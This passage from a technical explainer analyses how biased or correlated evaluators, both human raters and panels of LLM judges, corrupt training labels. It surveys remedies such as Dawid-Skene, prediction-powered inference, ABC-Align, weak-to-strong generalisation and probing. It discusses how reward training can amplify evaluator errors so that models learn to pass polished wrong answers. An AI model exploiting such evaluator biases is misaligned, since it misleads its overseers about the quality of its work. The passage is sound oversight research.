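Suppose panels of three evaluators mark the 1,000 answers from section 1. Besides R and B, the panels include a new evaluator, A, who is always right. The table shows the expected number of wrong labels after a majority vote and after Dawid and Skene's method.

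| Panel | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene | Error rates that the method estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three like R | 104 | 104 | 20% for each |
| Three like B | 200 | 200 | None for anyone |
| Two like B, one like A | 200 | 200 | A rejects 27% of right answers |
| One like B, two like A | 0 | 0 | B passes 44% of wrong answers |
| One each of A, B and R | 40 | 0 | The true rates for all three |

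With three evaluators like R, the majority is wrong when at least two of them err, which happens with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%. Dawid and Skene's method can't lower this error rate, because all three are equally reliable. It does give a confidence for each label, about 98% or more where the three agree and 77–83% where they split.

Three evaluators like B agree on every answer, so the method finds no errors and keeps all 200.

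In the third panel, two evaluators like B pass the 200 polished wrong answers and A rejects them. The majority vote counts 750 answers as right. Measured against these guessed labels, the pair makes no errors and A wrongly rejects 200 of the 750, or 27%. The next update changes no labels, so the algorithm stops.

A different starting guess would not necessarily help, because the false account, in which the pair is right, fits the marks better than the true one, in which A is right. If the pair is right, the three estimated matrices reproduce every combination of marks exactly. If A is right, each member of the pair passes 44% of the 450 wrong answers. If their errors were independent, they would both pass about 89 of these answers and disagree on about 222, but they pass the same 200 and never disagree. The method treats this perfect agreement as evidence that they are right.

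Quality checks based on agreement have the same flaw. Evaluator A disagrees with each colleague on 200 answers, while the other two never disagree with each other, so a company that dropped the evaluator with the lowest agreement would drop the accurate one.

The last panel has no accurate majority either, but the method still finds the truth. The majority vote passes the 40 polished wrong answers on which R agrees with B by chance. But R agrees with A on the other 160 disputed answers, which would be unlikely if B were right about them. The estimated probability that the 40 answers are right drops below one half after three rounds of updates and keeps falling. R makes as many errors as B, but R's errors are independent of the others', so R's marks provide usable evidence about who is right.

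### Allowing for errors that depend on the input

Dawid and Skene's model gives each evaluator one matrix for all inputs. Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu (2024), in *Noisy Label Learning with Instance-Dependent Outliers*, apply one matrix per evaluator to most inputs and let the rest, which they call outliers, have errors of their own. They show that with a single evaluator, the outliers cannot be identified even when a limit on their number is known, because a flexible network can fit all the labels without any outliers.

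Several evaluators make it possible to recognise outliers geometrically. Each answer can be represented as a point whose coordinates are the probabilities that each of three evaluators marks it "right". In a panel of two evaluators like B followed by A, right answers give (1, 1, 1) and plain wrong ones give (0, 0, 0). Any answer to which the usual matrices apply lies on the straight line between these points, even if its correctness is uncertain. Polished wrong answers give (1, 1, 0), so the method can flag them because they are off the line. In a panel of three evaluators like B, they give (1, 1, 1) and can't be distinguished from right answers.

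The guarantee has several conditions:

- Outliers make up at most half of the inputs.
- Their label probabilities do not fit any mixture of the usual matrices.
- For each class, some evaluator recognises it almost perfectly, and some input almost certainly belongs to it.

A second theorem replaces the last condition with a milder one, that the ordinary inputs cover a wide enough range of class probabilities. The theory therefore assumes a limit on the share of unusual inputs, but not that most evaluators are accurate.

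Flagging an answer does not tell us its correct label. Without the 200 flagged answers, nothing would stop the classifier from learning the rule "pass anything correct or polished" (see section 4).

In tests on real annotations, the method, COINNet, reached 92.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10N, compared with 90.1% for the next best of eleven other methods. On 15 classes of ImageNet photographs with an average annotator error rate of 42.7%, it reached 93.7%, compared with 81.1%. The comparison leaves out DivideMix, which did better on CIFAR-10N's majority-vote labels (section 7). Nguyen and colleagues concede that the assumption of rare outliers is debatable, since in principle all errors could depend on the input. *Label Correction of Crowdsourced Noisy Annotations with an Instance-Dependent Noise Transition Model* (Guo, Wang and Yi, 2023) also addresses crowds whose errors depend on the input.

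Another family of methods models the dependence between evaluators. *JABER* (2026) cites one that describes how the two model judges in each pair influence or resemble each other. *CARE* (2026) assumes that judges' scores depend on true quality and on hidden confounders, such as a shared taste for long answers. Its algorithm can separate these hidden factors but needs some other basis to decide which one is quality. With three evaluators like B and two like A, the marks contain two clear patterns, and either could reflect true quality.

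Medical statisticians face the same problem with diagnostic tests that share a mechanism. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* says that analysts need to know which tests depend on each other, ideally from an understanding of how the tests work. In the simulations of *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates of accuracy, but treating one imperfect test as perfect was much worse.

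### How often do model judges err together?

Developers increasingly use panels of language models as evaluators. If n judges have errors with an average pairwise correlation ρ, their average error rate varies as much as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so adding judges of the same kind soon stops helping.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and treated the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers from RewardBench. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for products in online shops.

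| Study | Panel | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 frontier and 5 small models | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations | 0.36 | 2.6 |

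All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would be expected. When the judges were unanimous, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, hardly better than its best member (71.8%), and Dawid and Skene's method was right on 70.7%. Kohli calculates that a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%.

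These numbers may overstate the judges' errors, because the human majority's answer counts as the correct one. If most people misread a sentence, judges who all read it correctly are scored as unanimously wrong.

Greater accuracy does not make judges' errors more independent. The three frontier models in Hossain and colleagues' test were each right on 91–93% of pairs, but made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and more accurate models did so more often. A model judge therefore tends to overrate less accurate models, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same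 one.

Errors can be highly correlated without a shared bias. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because even well-calibrated forecasters all make large errors when an unlikely event happens.

A low correlation between judges' errors does not guarantee a reliable majority vote either. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a smaller group of judges, the average correlation can fall while the majority becomes less reliable. All of these measurements needed reference answers to identify the errors, so a developer cannot calculate the correlation from the judges' votes alone.

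### How often do people err together?

There is less evidence on people, but CIFAR-10N allows a rough estimate. If its three annotators' errors were independent, 44% of the photographs would have at least one wrong label. The actual figure is 40.2% (section 6's "worst" labels), so some errors fall on the same photographs. Combined with the majority vote's error rate of 9%, these figures imply an average correlation between about 0.08 and 0.16. This is lower than for any panel in the table, but labelling photographs requires less judgement than comparing AI answers.

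Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the sentence task are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, roughly twice the figure for the nine models. But Kohli drew these labels at random from the pooled labels for each item, so the estimate reflects how far people struggle with the same items and can't show whether particular people err together. It also can't detect a misjudgement that most people share, because the majority label is defined as correct.

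*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) compared people with models on subjective labelling tasks. Even after accounting for what a model's label predicts, two people's labels correlated more strongly with each other than a person's label did with that model's. People therefore share something that the models lack, but without right answers to check against, it could be insight or bias. Ordinary agreement checks would also miss errors that people share because they work under the same conditions, as in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's untested hypothesis about strained evaluators.

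### When does a more varied panel help?

A varied panel helps when its members have different weaknesses, as A, B and R do. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) recommends building such a panel by combining models from different families, varying the prompts, and adding people who cannot see the models' labels. Its method allows errors to be correlated within a group of evaluators, but it needs at least three groups whose errors are independent of each other.

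The fact that two models come from different developers is weak evidence that their errors are independent. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. But Kohli's three most correlated pairs all came from different developers, and in Hossain and colleagues' test, frontier models from different companies correlated about as strongly (0.42) as three Gemini models did (0.40). Differences in capability mattered more. Pairs of one frontier and one small model correlated at only 0.07, and adding five small judges to six frontier ones doubled the equivalent number of independent judges. But the extra independence did not always make the verdict more accurate. On RewardBench, the three frontier models from different companies were right on 93.3% of pairs, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of eleven.

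Nobody has established why frontier models err together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests overlapping training data, similar architectures and training on human feedback as possible causes. Hossain and colleagues tested part of the last explanation by training three small models with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method from section 8. The average correlation between the judges' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153, so this kind of training alone probably does not explain the shared errors.

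The cause matters when developers add model judges to check human evaluators. If the models learned a preference for polish from people's labels, they would repeat the bias they are supposed to expose. A panel of a person, a frontier model and a small model would then unanimously pass every polished wrong answer, as three evaluators like B would.

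## What extra information separates the intended target from the evaluator's judgement?

If all members of a panel favour polished answers, their marks agree and the bias stays hidden. To detect it, developers need information beyond the marks. They can check some answers against the truth, specify a feature they suspect of misleading the evaluators, use what the model learned before it was trained on the marks, or look inside the trained model to see what it relies on.

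### What can 100 checked answers show?

Trusted labels are labels the developer knows match the intended target. Suppose a developer takes 100 random answers from section 1's example and determines which are right. About 20 of evaluator B's marks turn out to be wrong, all on polished answers. If B's errors had nothing to do with polish, about half would fall on plain answers, and the chance of all 20 falling on polished ones would be about one in a million. Evaluator R would also make about 20 errors, but on both styles.

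The audit succeeds easily because B's bias affects a fifth of all answers. If a bias affects only 1% of answers, 100 random checks will miss it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Finding at least one such error with 95% probability takes 299 checks, and a single error looks like a random slip rather than a bias.

Rare evaluator errors can still do harm when developers train a model on the evaluator's approval. Suppose the evaluator wrongly approves 1% of a model's answers to a hard question and rejects the other 99%. By the formula in section 8, training with β = 5 raises the share of these wrong answers from 1% to 60%. An audit of the original answers would probably miss the problem, so developers also need to check answers from the trained model.

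Checks find more errors when the developer knows where to look. If the 1% makes up half of all answers to medical questions, 100 checks on medical questions would find about 50 errors. But the developer would first have to suspect that the errors were in medical questions.

### Subtracting the evaluator's errors

Trusted labels can also correct a bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small trusted sample with many cheap labels from a machine-learning system. For an average, the estimate is

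(average cheap label on the large set) + (average of trusted label minus cheap label on the checked set).

The same arithmetic works for an evaluator's marks. Suppose B marks 10,000 answers and passes 75% of them. In a sample of 100 checked answers, B passes 75, but only 55 of the 100 are right. The correction is −20 percentage points, so the estimated share of right answers in the whole set is 55%.

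The 100 trusted labels alone would give the same 55%, with a standard error of 5.0 percentage points. Adding B's marks reduces the standard error to 4.0, and adding R's reduces it to 4.5. B's marks help more because B's errors all go the same way, so the gap between mark and truth varies less from answer to answer. A consistent bias is therefore easier to remove than random errors when estimating an average.

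The method gives valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about the quality of the evaluator's labels. *PPI++* (2023) adds an adjustable weight for these labels. For B's marks, the weight would be 0.73 and would reduce the standard error to 3.8. However, *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out that the evaluator's labels have to be independent of the checked data. If an automatic evaluator had trained on the same 100 checked answers, it might match them perfectly. The correction would then be zero, and the bias in its other labels would remain.

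The same idea works for training, with a loss in place of the average:

trusted loss + λ × (loss on marks for unchecked answers − loss on marks for checked answers).

The term in brackets is zero on average, so the corrected loss is right on average for any model and any λ. With λ = 1, the rule "pass the correct answers" has an expected loss of 0 + (20% − 20%) = 0. The rule "pass anything correct or polished" has an expected loss of 20% + (0 − 0) = 20%, so training favours the intended rule. In section 3, loss correction with B's exact class-level error rates favoured the wrong rule because it assumed that errors were unrelated to content. This correction doesn't need that assumption because it compares the mark with the truth on individual answers.

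The loss correction needs trusted labels on the answers where the evaluator is biased. If none of the 100 checks falls in the affected 1%, the corrected loss contains no evidence against the evaluator's judgements there.

### ABC-Align

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, apply this correction to preference training. Their cheap labels come from a teacher, a model that judges pairs of answers. They prove that if the correction is right on average, the gradient, which tells the model being trained how to change at each step, has a variance of at least S/n, however many teacher labels the developer adds. Here n is the number of trusted labels, and S is the part of the variation in their gradients that the teacher's gradients cannot predict.

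ABC-Align goes below this limit by accepting some of the teacher's bias. Its gradient is a weighted sum of three parts:

- weight a on the trusted labels
- weight b on the teacher's labels for the unchecked pairs
- weight 1 − a − b on the teacher's labels for the checked pairs

The bias that remains is 1 − a times the teacher's own bias. If D is the size of the teacher's bias and teacher labels are unlimited, the best value is

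a = D² / (D² + S/n).

When D² is nine times S/n, a is 0.9 and the trusted labels dominate, whereas at a ninth of S/n, a is 0.1 and training mostly follows the teacher. The method therefore allows more bias when there are few trusted labels. It adjusts the weights using estimates from each training batch.

The first experiment used simulated preferences. A true reward function gave weights to 20 features, and the teacher used the same function with a bias added in one fixed direction, much as section 1's evaluator adds 3 points for polish. The reward models learned from 50 trusted pairs and 5,000 teacher labels. When the teacher's bias was small, ABC-Align ranked new pairs about as well as training on teacher labels alone, and better than the unbiased corrections. As the bias grew, the method put more weight on the trusted labels, and its accuracy declined gradually.

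Most of the experiments on language models flipped labels at random, so they do not test bias. One comparison used real reward models as teachers, whose labels differed from people's mostly in style, such as wordiness and formatting. The trusted labels were human preferences for 5% of a data set of about 80,000 pairs. The table shows the percentage of held-out pairs on which the trained reward model agreed with people. PP-SSL is an earlier method whose correction is right on average.

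| Teacher | Teacher's agreement with people | Trusted labels only | All labels pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82 | 66 | 71 | 72 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74 | 66 | 68 | 71 | 78 |
| GPT-2-large | 66 | 66 | 64 | 70 | 73 |
| Untrained scorer | 50 | 66 | 55 | 66 | 71 |

In the last row, ABC-Align gained five points over the trusted labels alone, even though the teacher agreed with people only half of the time and so carried no information about their preferences. Frankel and colleagues explain that the method shifts weight back to the trusted labels, which would explain a tie but not a gain. Random labels pull predictions towards 50%, so they may have limited overfitting, as label smoothing does. If so, part of the gain in the other rows may have the same cause. The paper reports only overall agreement, which does not show whether the trained models stopped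 favouring wordy answers.

There are also theoretical limits on how many trusted labels cheap ones can save. Frankel and colleagues cite a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no correction that is right on average can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. They also cite a result by Mani and colleagues that *PPI++* can do worse than trusted labels alone when the cheap labels correlate too weakly with the truth.

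In the preference experiments, the human label counts as the truth, so ABC-Align corrects a model that disagrees with people. If people favour polish, the correction trains the model to favour it too. To correct human evaluators' errors, developers need labels from a better source, such as readers who have time to read the whole text in Wen and colleagues' task (section 5), or a complete set of tests for a program.

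In one of Frankel and colleagues' experiments, the extra information came from a program that could verify some of the answers. They used GRPO to train a three-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, and a noisy reward model scored the remaining answers. With verified rewards for 5% of the problems, the model solved 72.1% of test problems when trained with ABC-Align, and 1.5 to 2 percentage points fewer with PP-SSL.

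### Pairs that set a named feature against quality

A developer who suspects that a particular feature biases judgements can add training examples in which that feature goes with the worse answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues, whose tests of length, lists, jargon, agreement and vagueness appear in section 5, tried this on reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer showed the feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it, keeping the original winner labelled as better. They then fine-tuned the reward models on these new pairs together with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena.

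The share of test pairs on which the reward models contradicted the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, while general performance on RewardBench barely changed. But the share rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. The original models had rewarded lists about as much as people did, and agreement somewhat less than people did, so pushing against these features moved the models away from human judgement.

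The number of added pairs also matters. The evaluator who gives 2 points for correctness and 3 for polish prefers a polished wrong answer to a plain right one in about 73 of 100 such pairs. Adding 46 pairs with the opposite label to those 100 produces a tie. Restoring the true 2-point lead, which corresponds to an 88% preference for the right answer, takes about 500 added pairs. A developer who doesn't know the true lead can't tell how many pairs to add.

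Someone also has to choose the feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues chose five features and used the majority judgement of three people as their standard, so the method cannot remove a preference that most people share, or one that nobody thought to list. The same holds for Shapira and colleagues' penalty for agreement (section 8).

### Fairness constraints that undo biased labels

Research on fairness offers a way to correct a known bias without new labels. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, imagine a hiring manager who labels each qualified applicant from a disadvantaged group as unqualified with some probability v and labels everyone else correctly.

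Suppose the disadvantaged group makes up a quarter of all applicants and v is 70%. In both groups, the best rule accepts half of the applicants and has a 10% error rate. Of the applicants it accepts from the disadvantaged group, 90% are qualified but only 27% have a positive label, so plain training rejects the whole group.

Blum and Stangl add a constraint called equal opportunity, which requires the classifier to accept the same share of positively labeled people in each group. The best rule meets this constraint even on the biased labels, because the manager's errors remove positive labels at random within the disadvantaged group. The rule still accepts 90% of the people there who keep a positive label, as it does in the other group. A classifier that rejects everyone in the disadvantaged group accepts none of its positively labeled people, so the constraint would force it to accept none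 in the other group either. The table shows how often three rules disagree with the biased labels.

| Rule | Disagreement with biased labels | Meets the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule in both groups | 17.0% | Yes |
| Best rule in one group, reject all of the other | 11.3% | No |
| Reject everyone | 41.3% | Yes |

Training with the constraint chooses the best rule even though 70% of the disadvantaged group's qualified applicants are wrongly labelled unqualified. Blum and Stangl prove that this works for any v below 100% if the disadvantaged group is at most a third of the population and the best rule errs on fewer than a quarter of people. They assume unlimited data, groups with equal shares of qualified people, and errors that depend only on group and true label. Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extends the result to other data distributions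 and families of rules, provided that the best classifier is fair and robust.

Equalised odds also requires equal acceptance rates among people with a negative label, and this requirement excludes the best rule. Qualified applicants whom the manager mislabelled count as negatives, so the best rule appears to accept too many negatives from the disadvantaged group.

A different remedy gives more weight to the disadvantaged group's positive labels until they are as common as in the other group. It works when biased labelling is the only problem but can fail when some data are also missing. In one of Blum and Stangl's examples, a quarter of the group is qualified, the manager mislabels half of them as unqualified, and two thirds of the unqualified people are absent from the data. A quarter of the remaining labels are still positive, as in the other group, so the weights don't change. The right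 rule and a rule that rejects the whole group then fit the data equally well, but equal opportunity still recovers the right rule.

Evaluator B's errors pass wrong answers, so the constraint is the mirror image of equal opportunity. Among answers marked "wrong", the learner must reject the same share of polished and plain ones. Suppose B passes 99% of the polished wrong answers, or 198 of the 200. The intended rule rejects every answer marked "wrong" and disagrees with 198 marks. The rule "pass anything correct or polished" rejects the plain answers marked "wrong" but passes the polished ones, which violates the constraint. The rule "pass everything" meets the constraint but disagrees with 252 marks, so the learner picks the intended rule.

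This result depends on only two marks in 1,000. If B passes every polished wrong answer, no polished answer is marked "wrong", and the constraint has nothing to compare. If the textbook from section 7 is out of date and B was right about those 198 answers, the constraint makes the learner reject all of them.

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that the labeller tries to be accurate, so the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as a certain amount of bias allows. If the true labels have equal positive rates across groups, then the bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by a constant within each group. Reweighting the examples can cancel that constant without changing any label. To find the constant, the developer retrains the classifier with different weights until its predictions have equal positive rates across groups.

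If the constant for polished answers is 4, a recorded probability of 80% (odds of 4) corresponds to a true probability of 50% (odds of 1). An evaluator who adds a fixed number of points for polish makes this kind of error in preference labels. But an answer that B always passes has infinite odds of a "right" mark, and dividing those odds by 4 leaves them infinite. The method would also require polished and plain answers to be right equally often, whereas in section 1's example 60% of polished answers and 50% of plain answers are right.

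### Can a student see past its supervisor?

A model may have learned the difference between right and wrong answers before it sees any of the evaluator's labels. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in 2023 by training a strong model on a weaker model's labels, an approach they called weak-to-strong generalisation. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), their GPT-4-level model recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between the two models when it learned only from a GPT-2-level supervisor. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones. The gains were much weaker for reward models than for ordinary language tasks.

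Later theory explains when a student improves on its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives a bound that goes back to Charikar and colleagues:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε).

The misfit is how much the student's predictions differ from the supervisor's labels, and ε is a remainder term. A student that cannot reproduce all of the supervisor's errors improves on the supervisor by the amount it fails to reproduce. The bound usually assumes that the student can represent the true rule.

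Evaluator B shows why this assumption matters. Suppose three students fit B's marks by least squares, so each predicts B's average mark for any group of answers it cannot tell apart. Error is the average squared difference from the truth, and B's error is 0.200.

| What the student can detect | Misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness and polish | 0 | 0.200 |
| Correctness only | 0.111 | 0.089 |
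| Polish only | 0.125 | 0.325 |

The student that detects only correctness gives every wrong answer a score of 44%, because B passes 44% of them. With a threshold of 50%, it classifies every answer correctly. The student that detects both correctness and polish copies B exactly. The student that detects only polish disagrees with B most and is the worst of the three, because it can't represent the true rule. A large language model can detect both features, so nothing stops it from copying B.

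Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove the general version for linear students. When the student is an exact least-squares fit, its error is the error it would make with clean labels plus the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent. The marks do not show how large that part is. In one of their examples, two possible truths are consistent with the same unlabelled data and the same two supervisors. A student of the first supervisor has a higher squared error than that supervisor under one truth (4.25 against 3.25) and a lower one under the other (8.25 against 11.25). The best way to weight the two supervisors also differs between the two truths.

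Clean labels separate the intended target from the evaluator's judgement, and the number needed depends on how many supervisors the developer compares, not on how complex the student is. Li and Cai therefore use clean labels to choose which supervisors the student learns from. This takes far fewer labels than training the student on them directly, provided at least one mixture of supervisors is good.

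*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) notes that many of these theoretical results do not guarantee that gradient descent finds the better solution in practice. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* observes that earlier explanations assume the student has some advantage, such as greater capacity, heavier regularisation or early stopping, and asks whether such an advantage is necessary.

### What the confidence loss assumes

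Burns and colleagues improved their results with a confidence loss, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes as reinforcing the strong model's confidence in its own predictions. With this loss, the GPT-4-level student came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks. The training target mixes the supervisor's label (weight 1 − α) with the student's own prediction, rounded to yes or no (weight α). DivideMix combines labels and predictions similarly (section 4).

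Suppose the student initially gives a polished wrong answer a 20% chance of being right, and B marks it "right". The student's rounded prediction is "wrong", so the target is 1 − α, and the student keeps rejecting the answer if α is above one half. If it initially gives the answer a 60% chance, its rounded prediction agrees with B and the target is 100% for every α. The loss therefore protects the student's existing beliefs whether or not they are correct.

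*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* stresses the need to check whether the strong model knows the answer before improving its supervision. The method also depends on the kind of error. Burns and colleagues warned that future models will probably understand human behaviour in detail, which could make human errors easier to imitate than those of a small network. Any language model is trained on a lot of text that people found convincing.

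### Looking for answers that are consistent with each other

Another approach gives up the evaluator's labels and looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity that behaves like truth. In contrast-consistent search, which Burns and three other colleagues proposed in 2022, a small classifier called a probe reads this activity for two opposite statements, "this answer is right" and "this answer is wrong". If it gives them the probabilities p₁ and p₂, its loss is

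(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)².

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second pushes them away from 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25.

A probe that detects polish can satisfy both terms of the loss. It marks "this answer is right" as true for every polished answer and "this answer is wrong" as true for every plain one, so its loss is zero. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that arbitrary features can meet the consistency requirement in this way, and found in experiments that the method often picked up whatever feature was most prominent.

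*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a 2025 paper, describes a method that searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others. Fine-tuning on these labels matched training on correct ones in several tests and beat training on crowdworkers' labels. This is good evidence that models can contain knowledge their evaluators lack. But the method works only for concepts that are already prominent in the model, and labels based on how polished an answer is are also easy to predict from each other. The researchers could confirm that the prominent concept was the intended one on the tasks they tested because they had correct labels.

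### Removing a feature from inside the model

Two classifiers can give the same answers on all the training data and still rely on different features. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell biographies of professors from those of nurses, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the labels did not determine whether the classifier should use profession or gender.

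The researchers split the language model's internal activity into many features that a person could interpret from examples. They traced which features influenced the classifier, and a person removed those that concerned gender. After retraining, the classifier judged profession nearly as accurately as one trained on balanced data.

After the developer drops evaluator B's 200 wrong marks, the remaining marks leave the same ambiguity (section 4). Inspecting the model could show which rule it uses, and removing the polish feature would leave only the intended rule.

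If the student that detects everything is trained on all 1,000 of B's marks without the polish feature, it can detect only correctness, and it rejects every wrong answer. This works because B passes fewer than half of all wrong answers. If 60% of the wrong answers were polished, the student would score every wrong answer at 60% and pass them all. Removing the feature stops the student from treating polished answers differently, but it does not correct their labels.

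The method also assumes that the model represents polish and correctness separately. A feature such as "clear, well-organised argument" might reflect both, and removing it could lower accuracy. Whoever removes a feature must also know that it should not count.

### Which information separates the two worlds?

In Section 7, the same marks fit two possibilities. Either B is biased, or the textbook is out of date and B makes no errors. The table shows what each kind of information implies about the 200 polished answers that contradict the textbook.

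| Added information | If B is biased | If B is perfect | What the developer has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels on some of these answers | Reject (correct) | Pass (correct) | That the checkers do not share B's bias |
| A correction for polish | Reject (correct) | Reject (wrong) | That polish has no bearing on correctness |
| The model's own knowledge | Depends on the model's beliefs | Depends on the model's beliefs | That the model learned the truth earlier and training does not overwrite it |
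| Inspection of the model | The model uses polish | The model uses polish | Whether it should |

Trusted labels are the only information here that reliably differs between the two worlds. Counterfactual pairs, fairness constraints and feature removal enforce a judgement the developer has already made, and they do as much harm if it is wrong as good if it is right. The model's own knowledge can differ between the worlds, because text from a world with an outdated textbook may mention the new findings, but the developer cannot tell from the marks whether the model learned them.

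The kinds of information that are easier to get can still show where to use trusted labels. If inspection shows that the model relies on polish, the developer can use them on polished answers that contradict the textbook. In the two worlds of section 7, these answers are either all wrong or all right, so one trusted label is enough to tell which.
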